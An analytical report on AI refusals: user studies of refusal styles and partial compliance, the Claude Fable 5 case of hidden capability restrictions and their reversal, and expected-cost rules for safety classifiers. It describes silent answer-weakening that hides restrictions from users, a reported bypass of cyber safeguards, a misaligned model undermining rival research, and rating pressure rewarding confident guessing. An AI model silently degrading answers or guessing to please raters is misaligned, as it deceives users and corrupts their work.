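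The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both answers prompts and searches the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' fundamental rights and well-being.

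This doesn't settle whether OpenAI has to explain a withheld answer. The DSA never states whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, but legal scholars disagree. Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Article 17 would apply only to information that users provide. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) add in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's search function from its ordinary chat. It remains to be seen whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately.

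The designation could still lead to better notices indirectly. OpenAI's risk assessment has to consider how its content moderation systems affect risks, including risks to freedom of expression and information. The DSA lists changing the interface to give users more information as one possible remedy, but doesn't specifically require it. The DSA also leaves consumer protection law in force, so a company that sold access to one model and served another without telling the customer might face a claim under that law.

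## How people react to refusals, partial answers and explanations

Researchers have mostly studied reactions to refusals by showing people a refusal and asking them to rate it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else, and one that gave an opinion. One of its two studies covered requests the model was unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests that a policy restricted. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting one.

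All four styles are refusals. A later experiment also tested an answer that leaves out what the user asked for, with no notice of the omission.

### One question, five answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal, one of which was partial compliance. One of their test questions asked for ways to make fire without matches. The answers below are invented, but they follow the study's definitions:

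| Strategy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Explained refusal | I can't help with that, because instructions for starting fires could lead to injuries. |
| Redirection | I can't explain how to start a fire, but I can suggest ways to keep warm on a camping trip. |
| Partial compliance | People have made fire without matches for thousands of years, using friction, sparks or sunlight. It takes dry material, patience and practice. |
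| Full compliance | On a sunny day, hold a magnifying glass over dry grass and move it until the light shrinks to a bright point. Keep it still until the grass smokes, then blow gently. |

The partial answer includes no statement that anything is missing, because GPT-4o, which wrote the answers for the experiment, was instructed not to mention refusing or limits when partially complying. This version of partial compliance is therefore a hidden restriction, whereas in the other three refusals the model tells the user that it is declining.

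The 480 participants, all in the United States, each tried four simulated chatbots covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two harmless-sounding questions, imagining a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For the fire question, the motive was either preparing for a camping trip or destroying evidence of a crime. Each person received four full answers and one of each kind of refusal, and rated every answer on 7-point scales right after reading it, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

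The table shows how far each strategy's average rating was from that of a full answer:

| Rating | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
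| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |

People preferred a full answer to any other response, but in every comparison partial compliance lowered their ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.77 points over a direct refusal, and raised transparency by about twice as much.

### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive has a negligible effect on these ratings. In their analysis of ethical appropriateness, for example, the response strategy accounts for about 22% of the variation and the motive for 0.04%. The strongest predictor of satisfaction was how well the answer matched people's expectations. But participants rated their satisfaction and the match with their expectations moments apart on the same survey, so the two ratings may largely reflect the same opinion.

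The motive does seem to matter once the type of answer is taken into account, though perhaps not in the way the study reports. Zheng and colleagues write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their statistical model includes the motive, the strategy, the combination of the two, and whether the response was misaligned, meaning a refusal for a harmless motive or a full answer for a malicious one. The trouble is that the last of these adds no information. If *R* is 1 for any of the four refusal strategies and 0 for a full answer, and *M* is 1 for a malicious motive and 0 for a harmless one, then

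$$\text{misaligned} = R + M - 2RM$$

The model's individual coefficients therefore have no unique values, and reading one by itself can mislead. Their sums are still meaningful, because they give the average rating for each combination. For satisfaction, relative to a full answer with a harmless motive, they are:

| Strategy | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.33 |
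| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People who imagined a malicious motive were less dissatisfied with a direct refusal and, by the same calculation, rated it about a point more ethically appropriate. They were also less satisfied with a full answer. These effects cancel out, so the motive appears to make almost no difference on average. Partial compliance got nearly the same satisfaction rating with either motive, which supports the study's suggestion that it suits requests whose purpose is unclear.

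We can't infer much from these results about how real malicious users react to refusals. Someone who is only pretending to want to destroy evidence loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, and may even approve of the refusal.

### Repeated refusals

Each participant in that experiment saw each kind of refusal only once. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of repeated refusals. They showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some of the AI's answers were correct, and others contained errors the researchers had planted. Participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group.

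The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety. Half of the groups that saw refusals read only that the AI was unable to answer. The others also read a reason, which was either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. Average satisfaction with the refusals, from 1 to 5, was:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
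| Four refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanations clearly helped when people saw two refusals, but with four, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is repetition, since people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, while people who saw two read each reason once. The experiment can't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of repeated explanations. An operator that uses one stock message for every block could have this problem too.

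After the 18 questions, participants answered a survey about AI refusals in general, including whether these were a sign of failure. Those who had read explanations viewed refusals less negatively, while the number of refusals had no significant effect. This measure was exploratory, so another experiment should confirm the result before an operator relies on it.

Participants also rated the whole system on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and future use. These ratings didn't differ significantly among the five groups, even though people strongly disliked the individual refusals. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses did fall slightly, from 3.38 with no refusals to 3.21 with two explained ones. This is about what simple arithmetic predicts. Replacing two answers of average satisfaction with two refusals rated 1.91 would lower the average by

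$$\frac{2}{18} \times (3.38 - 1.91) \approx 0.16$$

The refusals didn't appear to lower or raise people's opinion of the other answers. Participants rated those answers no more accurate than the answers of a system that never refused, even though a system that sometimes admits it can't answer might seem more careful and its other answers more reliable.

### People who want a definite answer

Nahar and colleagues also measured participants' *need for cognitive closure*, a personality trait that combines a desire for definite answers with a dislike of uncertainty. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

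People who scored high on this trait (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Among people with average or low scores, the ratings didn't differ significantly. High scorers also viewed refusals more negatively after seeing four than after seeing two, but they didn't dislike the individual refusals more than other people did.

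People with high scores were also worse at spotting false answers. They rated correct answers only 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with low scores. An operator that cut refusals in response to complaints might therefore please the users who are most likely to believe a wrong answer.

Even participants who noticed errors often preferred a false answer to a refusal. In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. A model trained on such ratings may learn that guessing gets higher ratings than answering "I don't know".

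### What models say when they refuse

The refusals in these experiments followed the researchers' templates. To find out how models refuse on their own, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. The remaining 77% were messages that didn't provide what the user had asked for. The reasons the models gave in them were as follows, with invented examples:

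| Reason given | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, wrong or illegal | 70% | "I won't help with this because it would hurt someone." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The model's rules don't allow it | 6% | "My guidelines don't let me discuss this." |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% | "I don't have access to those records." |

The reason given for a refusal affects who gets the blame. Telling a user "it would hurt someone" implies that the request was wrong, whereas "my guidelines don't allow it" puts the responsibility on the system. All of these prompts were harmful, so the criticism may often have been fair, but it would be unfair after a false positive.

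Refusals have also become less apologetic. The OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that refusals that opened apologetically still tended to moralise.

This tone could do the most damage in conversations about self-harm. The models' refusals were more sympathetic on this subject than on any other, but about 40% of them still described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of someone already in distress. They studied only the models' words, so they can't show whether it does.

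More than half of the refusals included an offer to help with something else, and 39% provided an alternative. Some of these would probably count as partial compliance under the broader definition in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted an answer as partial only if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user had requested, so the 4% may understate how common partial answers are. The classification of alternatives is also less certain. GPT-5.5, which sorted the responses, agreed with human reviewers 95% of the time on whether a model had complied, but only 83% of the time on whether a refusal had provided an alternative.

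Zheng and colleagues likewise found that models used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. They suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers often train language models with *reward models*, which score possible answers. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance last, although people had liked it best of the four kinds of refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described earlier, rewards partial answers more directly.

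### Liking an answer without knowing what is missing

Partial compliance is popular, possibly because people value the general information even when they notice that the answer is vague, or because they don't realise that the model has held anything back.

The ratings partly support both. Participants rated partial answers 1.34 points lower than full answers on compliance, so at least some noticed a difference. But they rated redirection 3.13 points lower, which suggests that many saw the partial answer as mostly doing what they had asked.

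The transparency ratings are more troubling because people rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although the refusal gave a reason and the partial answer hid the restriction. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but even a tie would be odd if people had known about the restriction. The survey asked how transparent the chatbot *seemed*, and people may not suspect that a fluent answer without a refusal is hiding anything.

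Research outside AI makes this more plausible. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave some of their 1,261 participants full information about a hypothetical situation and gave others roughly half of it. They argue that people assume they have enough information because they rarely consider what they might be missing. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that alerting people to missing information reduces such errors, and a restraint notice is an alert of this kind.

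Even a reviewer may miss what an answer leaves out. *IatroBench* (2026) tested how models respond to medical questions from patients and from doctors. In one case, a model gave a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refused to give it to a patient. The benchmark's main AI judge found no harm from omissions in 86.6% of the cases where a more structured evaluation did find some. A patient who has never seen the schedule is less able than the judge to notice that it is missing.

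Explanations can also raise satisfaction without improving understanding. In the experiment on repeated refusals, the researchers assigned the reasons by rotating them across the questions, so "I found conflicting information" didn't describe anything a model had found. People were still more satisfied when they read it. A plausible false reason might please users as much as the true one.

If people like partial compliance because they value the general information, an operator can add a restraint notice and keep most of the benefit. If they like it because they haven't noticed the omission, a notice may make it much less popular, but would also correct their mistake. Zheng and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations because none of their partial answers came with a notice. For a fairer test, researchers could show some people the partial answer about making fire and others the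 same answer with "I've left out the instructions" at the end, then ask both groups what the answer had left out and why.

### From first impressions to later trust

Satisfaction, understanding and later trust can move in different directions, and the studies mostly cover the first:

| Study | Satisfaction | Accurate understanding of the restriction | Later trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | Frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance | Not among the main findings | Not among the main findings |
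| Zheng and colleagues | After each answer | No, only how transparent the chatbot seemed | No, only how likely people thought they were to use it again |
| Nahar and colleagues | After each answer | No | Partly, through ratings of the system at the end of one session |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No |

Sessions in the experiment on repeated refusals typically lasted about 17 minutes. That is long enough to show that a few refusals don't immediately ruin people's opinion of a system, but someone who uses a chatbot for months may react differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues for studying refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop over time.

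Users may not discover a hidden omission just by continuing to use a system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which an assistant tried to persuade people. When participants got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the assistant came to reflect how accurate it had been. Without feedback, their reliance didn't change systematically, however often the assistant had been wrong. Similarly, users who never learn that an answer was incomplete have little reason to trust the system less. They could therefore rate it highly and keep using it despite a serious misunderstanding.

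Trust can fall when people find out that a system misled them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw the tactics exposed rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't. Trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers had told everyone about the agent's real incentive.

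Leaving out dangerous details is far less hostile than manipulating someone, so it might reduce trust much less. But a user who thought a partial answer was transparent could easily change their mind on learning that the system had deliberately left out the useful part. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 is a real example of how people react to a hidden restriction.

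## Restricting output without telling the user

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced one set of restrictions prominently and disclosed another only in a technical document. The prominent set covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that users would be told each time.

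The other restriction appeared on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page report on its abilities and risks. It applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips to run them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

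Anthropic said it might weaken the answers by changing the prompt before the model read it, adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, or applying a small amount of extra training. As with safe completion, there is no fuller answer to compare with the one the user receives.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected the restriction to make the model worse at developing frontier models but otherwise to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

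### Two days of criticism

The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects responses from AI researchers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic. They made two kinds of complaint, and notifying users could address only one.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, which would increase its power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about its effect on researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

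Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to hiding the restriction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cyber and biology filters, even if they were frustrating, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too.

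Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The company apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests already did.

On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to match. Section 1.5 of the *System Card* (2026) now treats all of Fable 5's fallback classifiers alike, with the notices described earlier for the apps and the API. In some other Claude interfaces, Opus answers automatically and the switch appears in the session record.

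After the reversal, Anthropic still restricts these requests, but it now tells users and gives them an answer from Opus instead of a weakened one from Fable 5. In a follow-up, Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change hadn't fully repaired the broken trust.

Anthropic wrote in the card that it restricted this help because it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without adequate safeguards. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. After the reversal, a spokesperson also cited national security, saying that the safeguards keep Claude from helping foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in areas such as chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says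 its AI will now tell users*). These reasons for restricting the help don't by themselves explain why Anthropic hid the restriction.

### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic's reason for hiding it was that people can probe a visible safeguard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the company's statement and fills in the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. A notice tells the user that the classifier flagged the request. An answer without a notice tells them that it didn't.
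2. Someone determined to misuse the model can learn from many such results what the classifier misses.
3. To compensate, the company has to flag a wider range of requests, including many that are probably harmless.
4. If users never learn the result, the company can flag only the requests it really cares about, so fewer harmless users are affected.

Anthropic calls the extra range in step 3 a *safety margin*. The company knows that most requests in this range are harmless, so the false positives it produces are deliberate.

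Something similar to step 3 happened to the cyber safeguards that same month. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

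That case supports the link between resisting attacks and flagging harmless requests. It doesn't show that notices helped anyone find the gap, and a hidden cyber safeguard could have had the same gap.

The argument is also weaker than it looks as a reason for hiding this restriction, because Anthropic was already using an alternative for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, told users about each fallback, and planned to narrow the classifier later. It could have done the same for AI development, though a broad block would probably have annoyed many more of the programmers who use Claude, because code for training AI models looks a lot like other code. Anthropic's main explanation was that a robust visible safeguard takes time to build, while a hidden one let it launch quickly. It said the hidden safeguard had very few false positives.

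Nobody outside Anthropic could check that last claim, including the many people Mowshowitz noticed insisting that the true rate must have been far above 0.03%. By contrast, when a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a visible downgrade to Opus, the mistake was obvious. The same question soon got a normal answer. A company that hides a safeguard loses most of the error reports that users could send about a visible one, and has to find its false positives by itself.

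### What the user loses

Users can respond to a restriction only if they know about it. A fallback notice lets them reword an ambiguous request, appeal, or take the work to another company's model. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it also pointed users to feedback buttons and an appeal form, which are of little use to someone who thinks the answer was the best the model could do.

The user also pays for the weaker answer. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions researchers' concern that they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Opus at launch, so a user might have been paying the higher price for help that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

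For researchers, the bigger problem is that a hidden restriction can corrupt results. Understanding AI reports that critics were worried about academics who benchmark the model. A test in the system card shows how much difference a restriction can make, even though this one was visible. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 coding tasks, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards | 88.0% |
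| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. But in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Anthropic could report this because each fallback left a record. If the safeguard had silently weakened those attempts instead, an outside tester would have seen the lower score without knowing its cause.

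Hiding the restriction could also make it harder to spot a misbehaving model. One risk Anthropic assesses is that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz points out the tension between that concern and a safeguard meant to hold back rivals' research. An engineer at another company who received oddly poor code from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether it came from an ordinary mistake, Anthropic's policy, or a model acting against its user.

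Many critics used the word "sabotage", which may overstate what Anthropic did. The passage described limiting the model's effectiveness and didn't mention inserting deliberate errors. But the two may be hard to keep separate in practice. In Section 7.6 of the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched didn't increase the signs of distress.

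### One failed experiment, two explanations

Suppose Tomasz, a researcher at a small university lab, thinks that showing a language model its training data in a different order will make it learn faster. He asks Fable 5 to write the training code and runs the experiment, but the new order makes no difference. The idea may be wrong, or a classifier may have mistaken the project for frontier development, leading Fable 5 to write worse code than it could have.

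How much Tomasz should still believe in the idea depends on which of these is more likely. Assume that:

- before the experiment, the idea has a 50% chance of being right
- if it is right, the experiment works 80% of the time with full help and 20% of the time with weakened help
- if it is wrong, the experiment never works

If *w* is the chance that Fable 5 weakened its help, the chance that the idea is right after a failure is

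$$\frac{0.5(0.2 + 0.6w)}{0.5(0.2 + 0.6w) + 0.5} = \frac{0.2 + 0.6w}{1.2 + 0.6w}$$

| What Tomasz knows about the help | Chance that the idea is right after a failure |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 gave its full help | 17% |
| Fable 5 gave weakened help | 44% |
| There was a 30% chance of weakened help | 28% |

If an experiment fails with Fable 5's full help, Tomasz has a good reason to move on. If it fails with weakened help, that is only weak evidence against the idea, because the experiment would probably have failed even if the idea were right. If Tomasz doesn't know that Fable 5 weakened its help, he will assume the idea has a 17% chance of being right and may abandon it, when the chance is still 44%.

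Anthropic's side of the argument is that this would rarely happen. If a hidden safeguard can be narrower, Tomasz is more likely to get Fable 5's full help under the hidden version than under the visible one. Mowshowitz compares hidden restrictions on 0.03% of requests with a visible drop to a weaker model on 0.3%, which is ten times as many. If mistakes rise in the same proportion, hiding the safeguard is better for harmless users only when

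$$\text{cost of a hidden mistake} < 10 \times \text{cost of a visible mistake}$$

After a visible mistake, Tomasz might spend an hour checking Opus's code or trying another model. A hidden one could waste two weeks of his work, about 80 hours, and lose him a good idea. The visible version is clearly better for him, even with ten times as many mistakes. It might not be better for a student who asks how AI chips work out of curiosity, since a slightly vaguer explanation would do little harm and might be preferable to ten needless interruptions.

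If Tomasz were instead an engineer at a rival company that was breaking Anthropic's terms, the two wasted weeks would benefit Anthropic, and a notice would let the engineer switch models at once. This is the strongest case for secrecy. But the safeguard slows the engineer down by leaving them unaware that anything is wrong, and hidden mistakes do so much harm to Tomasz for the same reason. The engineer's company probably has more staff and more alternative models to help it catch bad advice, so the deception may work better on the small lab.

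Hidden restrictions also harm people whose answers Fable 5 never weakened. Mowshowitz argues that hidden restrictions on 0.1% of organisations would do more damage than visible ones if 10% or more of organisations began to worry about them. At 10%, about 100 organisations would be worried for every one affected, each wondering whether the restrictions had caused any strange result. Reliable notices remove that worry because if Tomasz sees none, he can rule out the safeguard and look for the problem elsewhere.

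### Is a general disclosure enough?

Anthropic disclosed the hidden restriction's purpose, methods and estimated reach in the model's system card. Someone could argue that this was enough notice, since users could read the card and decide whether to use the model.

The disclosure was worth having because critics learned of the policy from it, and Anthropic reversed the policy less than two days after the launch. If the company had said nothing, the restriction might have lasted for months. A general document also gives journalists, regulators and customers something to hold the company to.

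But it couldn't tell Tomasz what happened to his own request. Even its figures are hard to use. The average of 0.03% suggests that he can ignore the possibility, but the restriction was concentrated in certain organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent 0.1% of the traffic, the share of their requests affected would be

$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%$$

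This is only a rough illustration, because those organisations may send far more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller. Still, a lab that trains language models would face a risk much higher than the headline figure, and the lab couldn't work out how much higher.

Few users would have read page 13, and the launch announcement would have misled those who read only that. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about fallbacks and wrote that Fable 5's performance in sessions without one was "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. Sessions with secretly weakened answers had no fallback, so the announcement would have given their users a specific reason to believe that the answers had not been weakened.

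The original card disclosed the restriction and ruled out a switch to another model. Engadget nevertheless reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that its documentation didn't disclose this. Quiroz-Gutierrez also described the hidden version of the restriction as a switch to a less capable model. Ordinary users can't be expected to have understood a policy that reporters covering the story misunderstood.

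The revised card is little help to later readers. Its changelog mentions an "initial version" of the safeguards, and Section 7.6 explains that the safeguards modified the model's capabilities while it was running. Neither passage mentions that Anthropic had intended to keep these changes from users.

A general disclosure works better for a restriction that applies to everyone equally. If a company announces that its chatbot never recommends individual shares, a user who asks for a share tip already knows why there isn't one. Mowshowitz notes that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, often through training, which is a fair objection to treating Anthropic's policy as unique. But a trained tendency is part of the model that everyone tests and uses, whereas a classifier that weakens selected answers can give a user worse answers than reviewers got.

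A delayed notice might be a reasonable compromise. For example, Anthropic could have told each organisation at the end of the month which requests it had restricted. That would make probing much slower, and Tomasz would learn about the weakened code before publishing the result, though perhaps not before giving up on the idea.

### False positives after the reversal

Anthropic warned that making the restriction visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The suspension on 12 June came only days later, so users had little time to judge the visible version before the service stopped. Over the following months, Anthropic tightened one of Fable's visible safeguards and relaxed others:

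| Date | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Stricter cyber classifier for Fable 5 | More fallbacks during harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with updated cyber safeguards | Fewer cyber false positives than Fable 5 had at launch |

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules for what it should flag, asking experts for comments and retraining it. Questions about symptoms or lab results now trigger it much less often. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers it because that work is dual-use.

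According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the model's hacking abilities had grown. The safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

These changes are evidence that a visible safeguard doesn't have to stay broad, but they involve biology and cybersecurity, so they are only indirect evidence about AI development. The best evidence about AI development is that by September Anthropic was charging for refusals about frontier development, which it did only in categories where it had measured few false positives. If that measurement is right, the visible version had become fairly precise within about three months. Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate that would allow a comparison with the hidden version.

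The introduction to the Fable 5.1 card no longer has a section on novel safeguards, and it gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. The API documentation still listed the restriction on AI development that month, but someone who read only the introduction could easily think it had been removed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes another way to reduce false positives. Fable 5.2 keeps its strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through expanded verification programmes. Checking who is asking helps because a harmless researcher and a malicious one may send the same request, and no classifier can tell them apart by the text alone. The two programmes cover the life sciences and cybersecurity, so neither would help Tomasz.

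## Choosing an action when the flag may be wrong

The operator can block flagged answers if nearly every flag is right, and show them if nearly every flag is wrong. Most checks fall in between, so the operator has to weigh the harm of showing bad answers against the loss of good ones.

### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful. The expected cost of an action is

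$$p \times (\text{cost if harmful}) + (1-p) \times (\text{cost if harmless})$$

and the operator chooses the action for which this is lowest. Suppose it settles on these costs:

| Action | Cost if the answer is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Show | 100 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 8 | 2 |
| Block | 0 | 10 |

The losses in this example are invented, and only their ratios matter. Showing a harmful answer has a loss of 100, ten times the loss from blocking a good one. Rewriting a harmful answer has a loss of 8 because we assume 8% of such rewrites are still just as harmful. Rewriting a good answer has a loss of 2 because it removes some useful detail.

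The expected costs are then 100*p* for showing, 2 + 6*p* for rewriting and 10 − 10*p* for blocking:

| Probability that the answer is harmful | Show | Rewrite | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 9.9 | Show |
| 20% | 20.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 | Rewrite |
| 80% | 80.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | Block |

To find where the best action changes, set two expected costs equal:

$$100p = 2 + 6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{94} \approx 2.1\%$$

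$$2 + 6p = 10 - 10p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 50\%$$

Showing the output has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the flag is correct is below about 2.1%. Rewriting has the lowest from there to 50%, and blocking does above 50%. Without a rewriter, the operator would switch from showing to blocking at about 9.1%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, about 31% of the flagged answers were harmful. An operator with these costs should therefore rewrite every flagged answer if it has to treat them all the same way. If the check also gives each answer a reliable score, the operator can do better by blocking the flagged answers that are almost certainly harmful and rewriting the others.

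### When harm costs more

Now suppose harm is *k* times as costly, so that showing a harmful answer costs 100*k* and rewriting one costs 8*k*. The boundaries become

$$\text{show/rewrite} = \frac{1}{46k+1} \qquad \text{rewrite/block} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

| Cost of showing a harmful answer | Show below | Rewrite between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.1% and 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% and 9.1% | 9.1% |
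| 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.002% and 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the middle set of costs, the operator should block an answer even when the probability of harm is only 10%. Nine of every ten such blocks are mistakes, but together they do less damage than the harm that rewriting would let through.

The choice also depends on how often the rewriter fails. If 30% of its rewrites of harmful answers were still harmful, instead of 8%, blocking in the original example would have a lower expected loss than rewriting once the chance that the flagged answer is harmful reached 21%.

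### Scores and probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the answers that score 0.3 are harmful.

Many scores fail this test. Yibo Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general-purpose language models about 1,400 items to moderate, half of them harmful, and all six were overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the classifiers Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable.

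A common remedy is *temperature scaling*, which converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back. In the Safety-Flag tests, this cut the calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size. It changed none of the verdicts, because it leaves every score on the same side of 50%. But it can change the action under the expected-cost rule, where one boundary is 2.1%. With a constant of 3, for example, a score of 2% becomes 21%, so the operator should rewrite the answer instead of showing it.

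A score calibrated on a test set can be too high for live traffic, where harm is rarer. Suppose half of the test answers were harmful but only 1% of live ones are. If harmful answers look the same in both settings, and so do harmless ones, the operator has to divide the odds by 99. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%. The action with the lowest expected loss then changes from blocking to rewriting.

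*Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, cites a comparison on real user traffic in which 77.7% of one guard's flags were correct, compared with 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard. Given the costs above, an operator should block what the first guard flags and rewrite what the second one flags. Some of the gap may arise because Qwen3Guard's policy also covers types of content that the Polish categories leave out.

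Some guards rarely give the intermediate scores an operator would need to pick out uncertain answers for rewriting. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before giving its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one.

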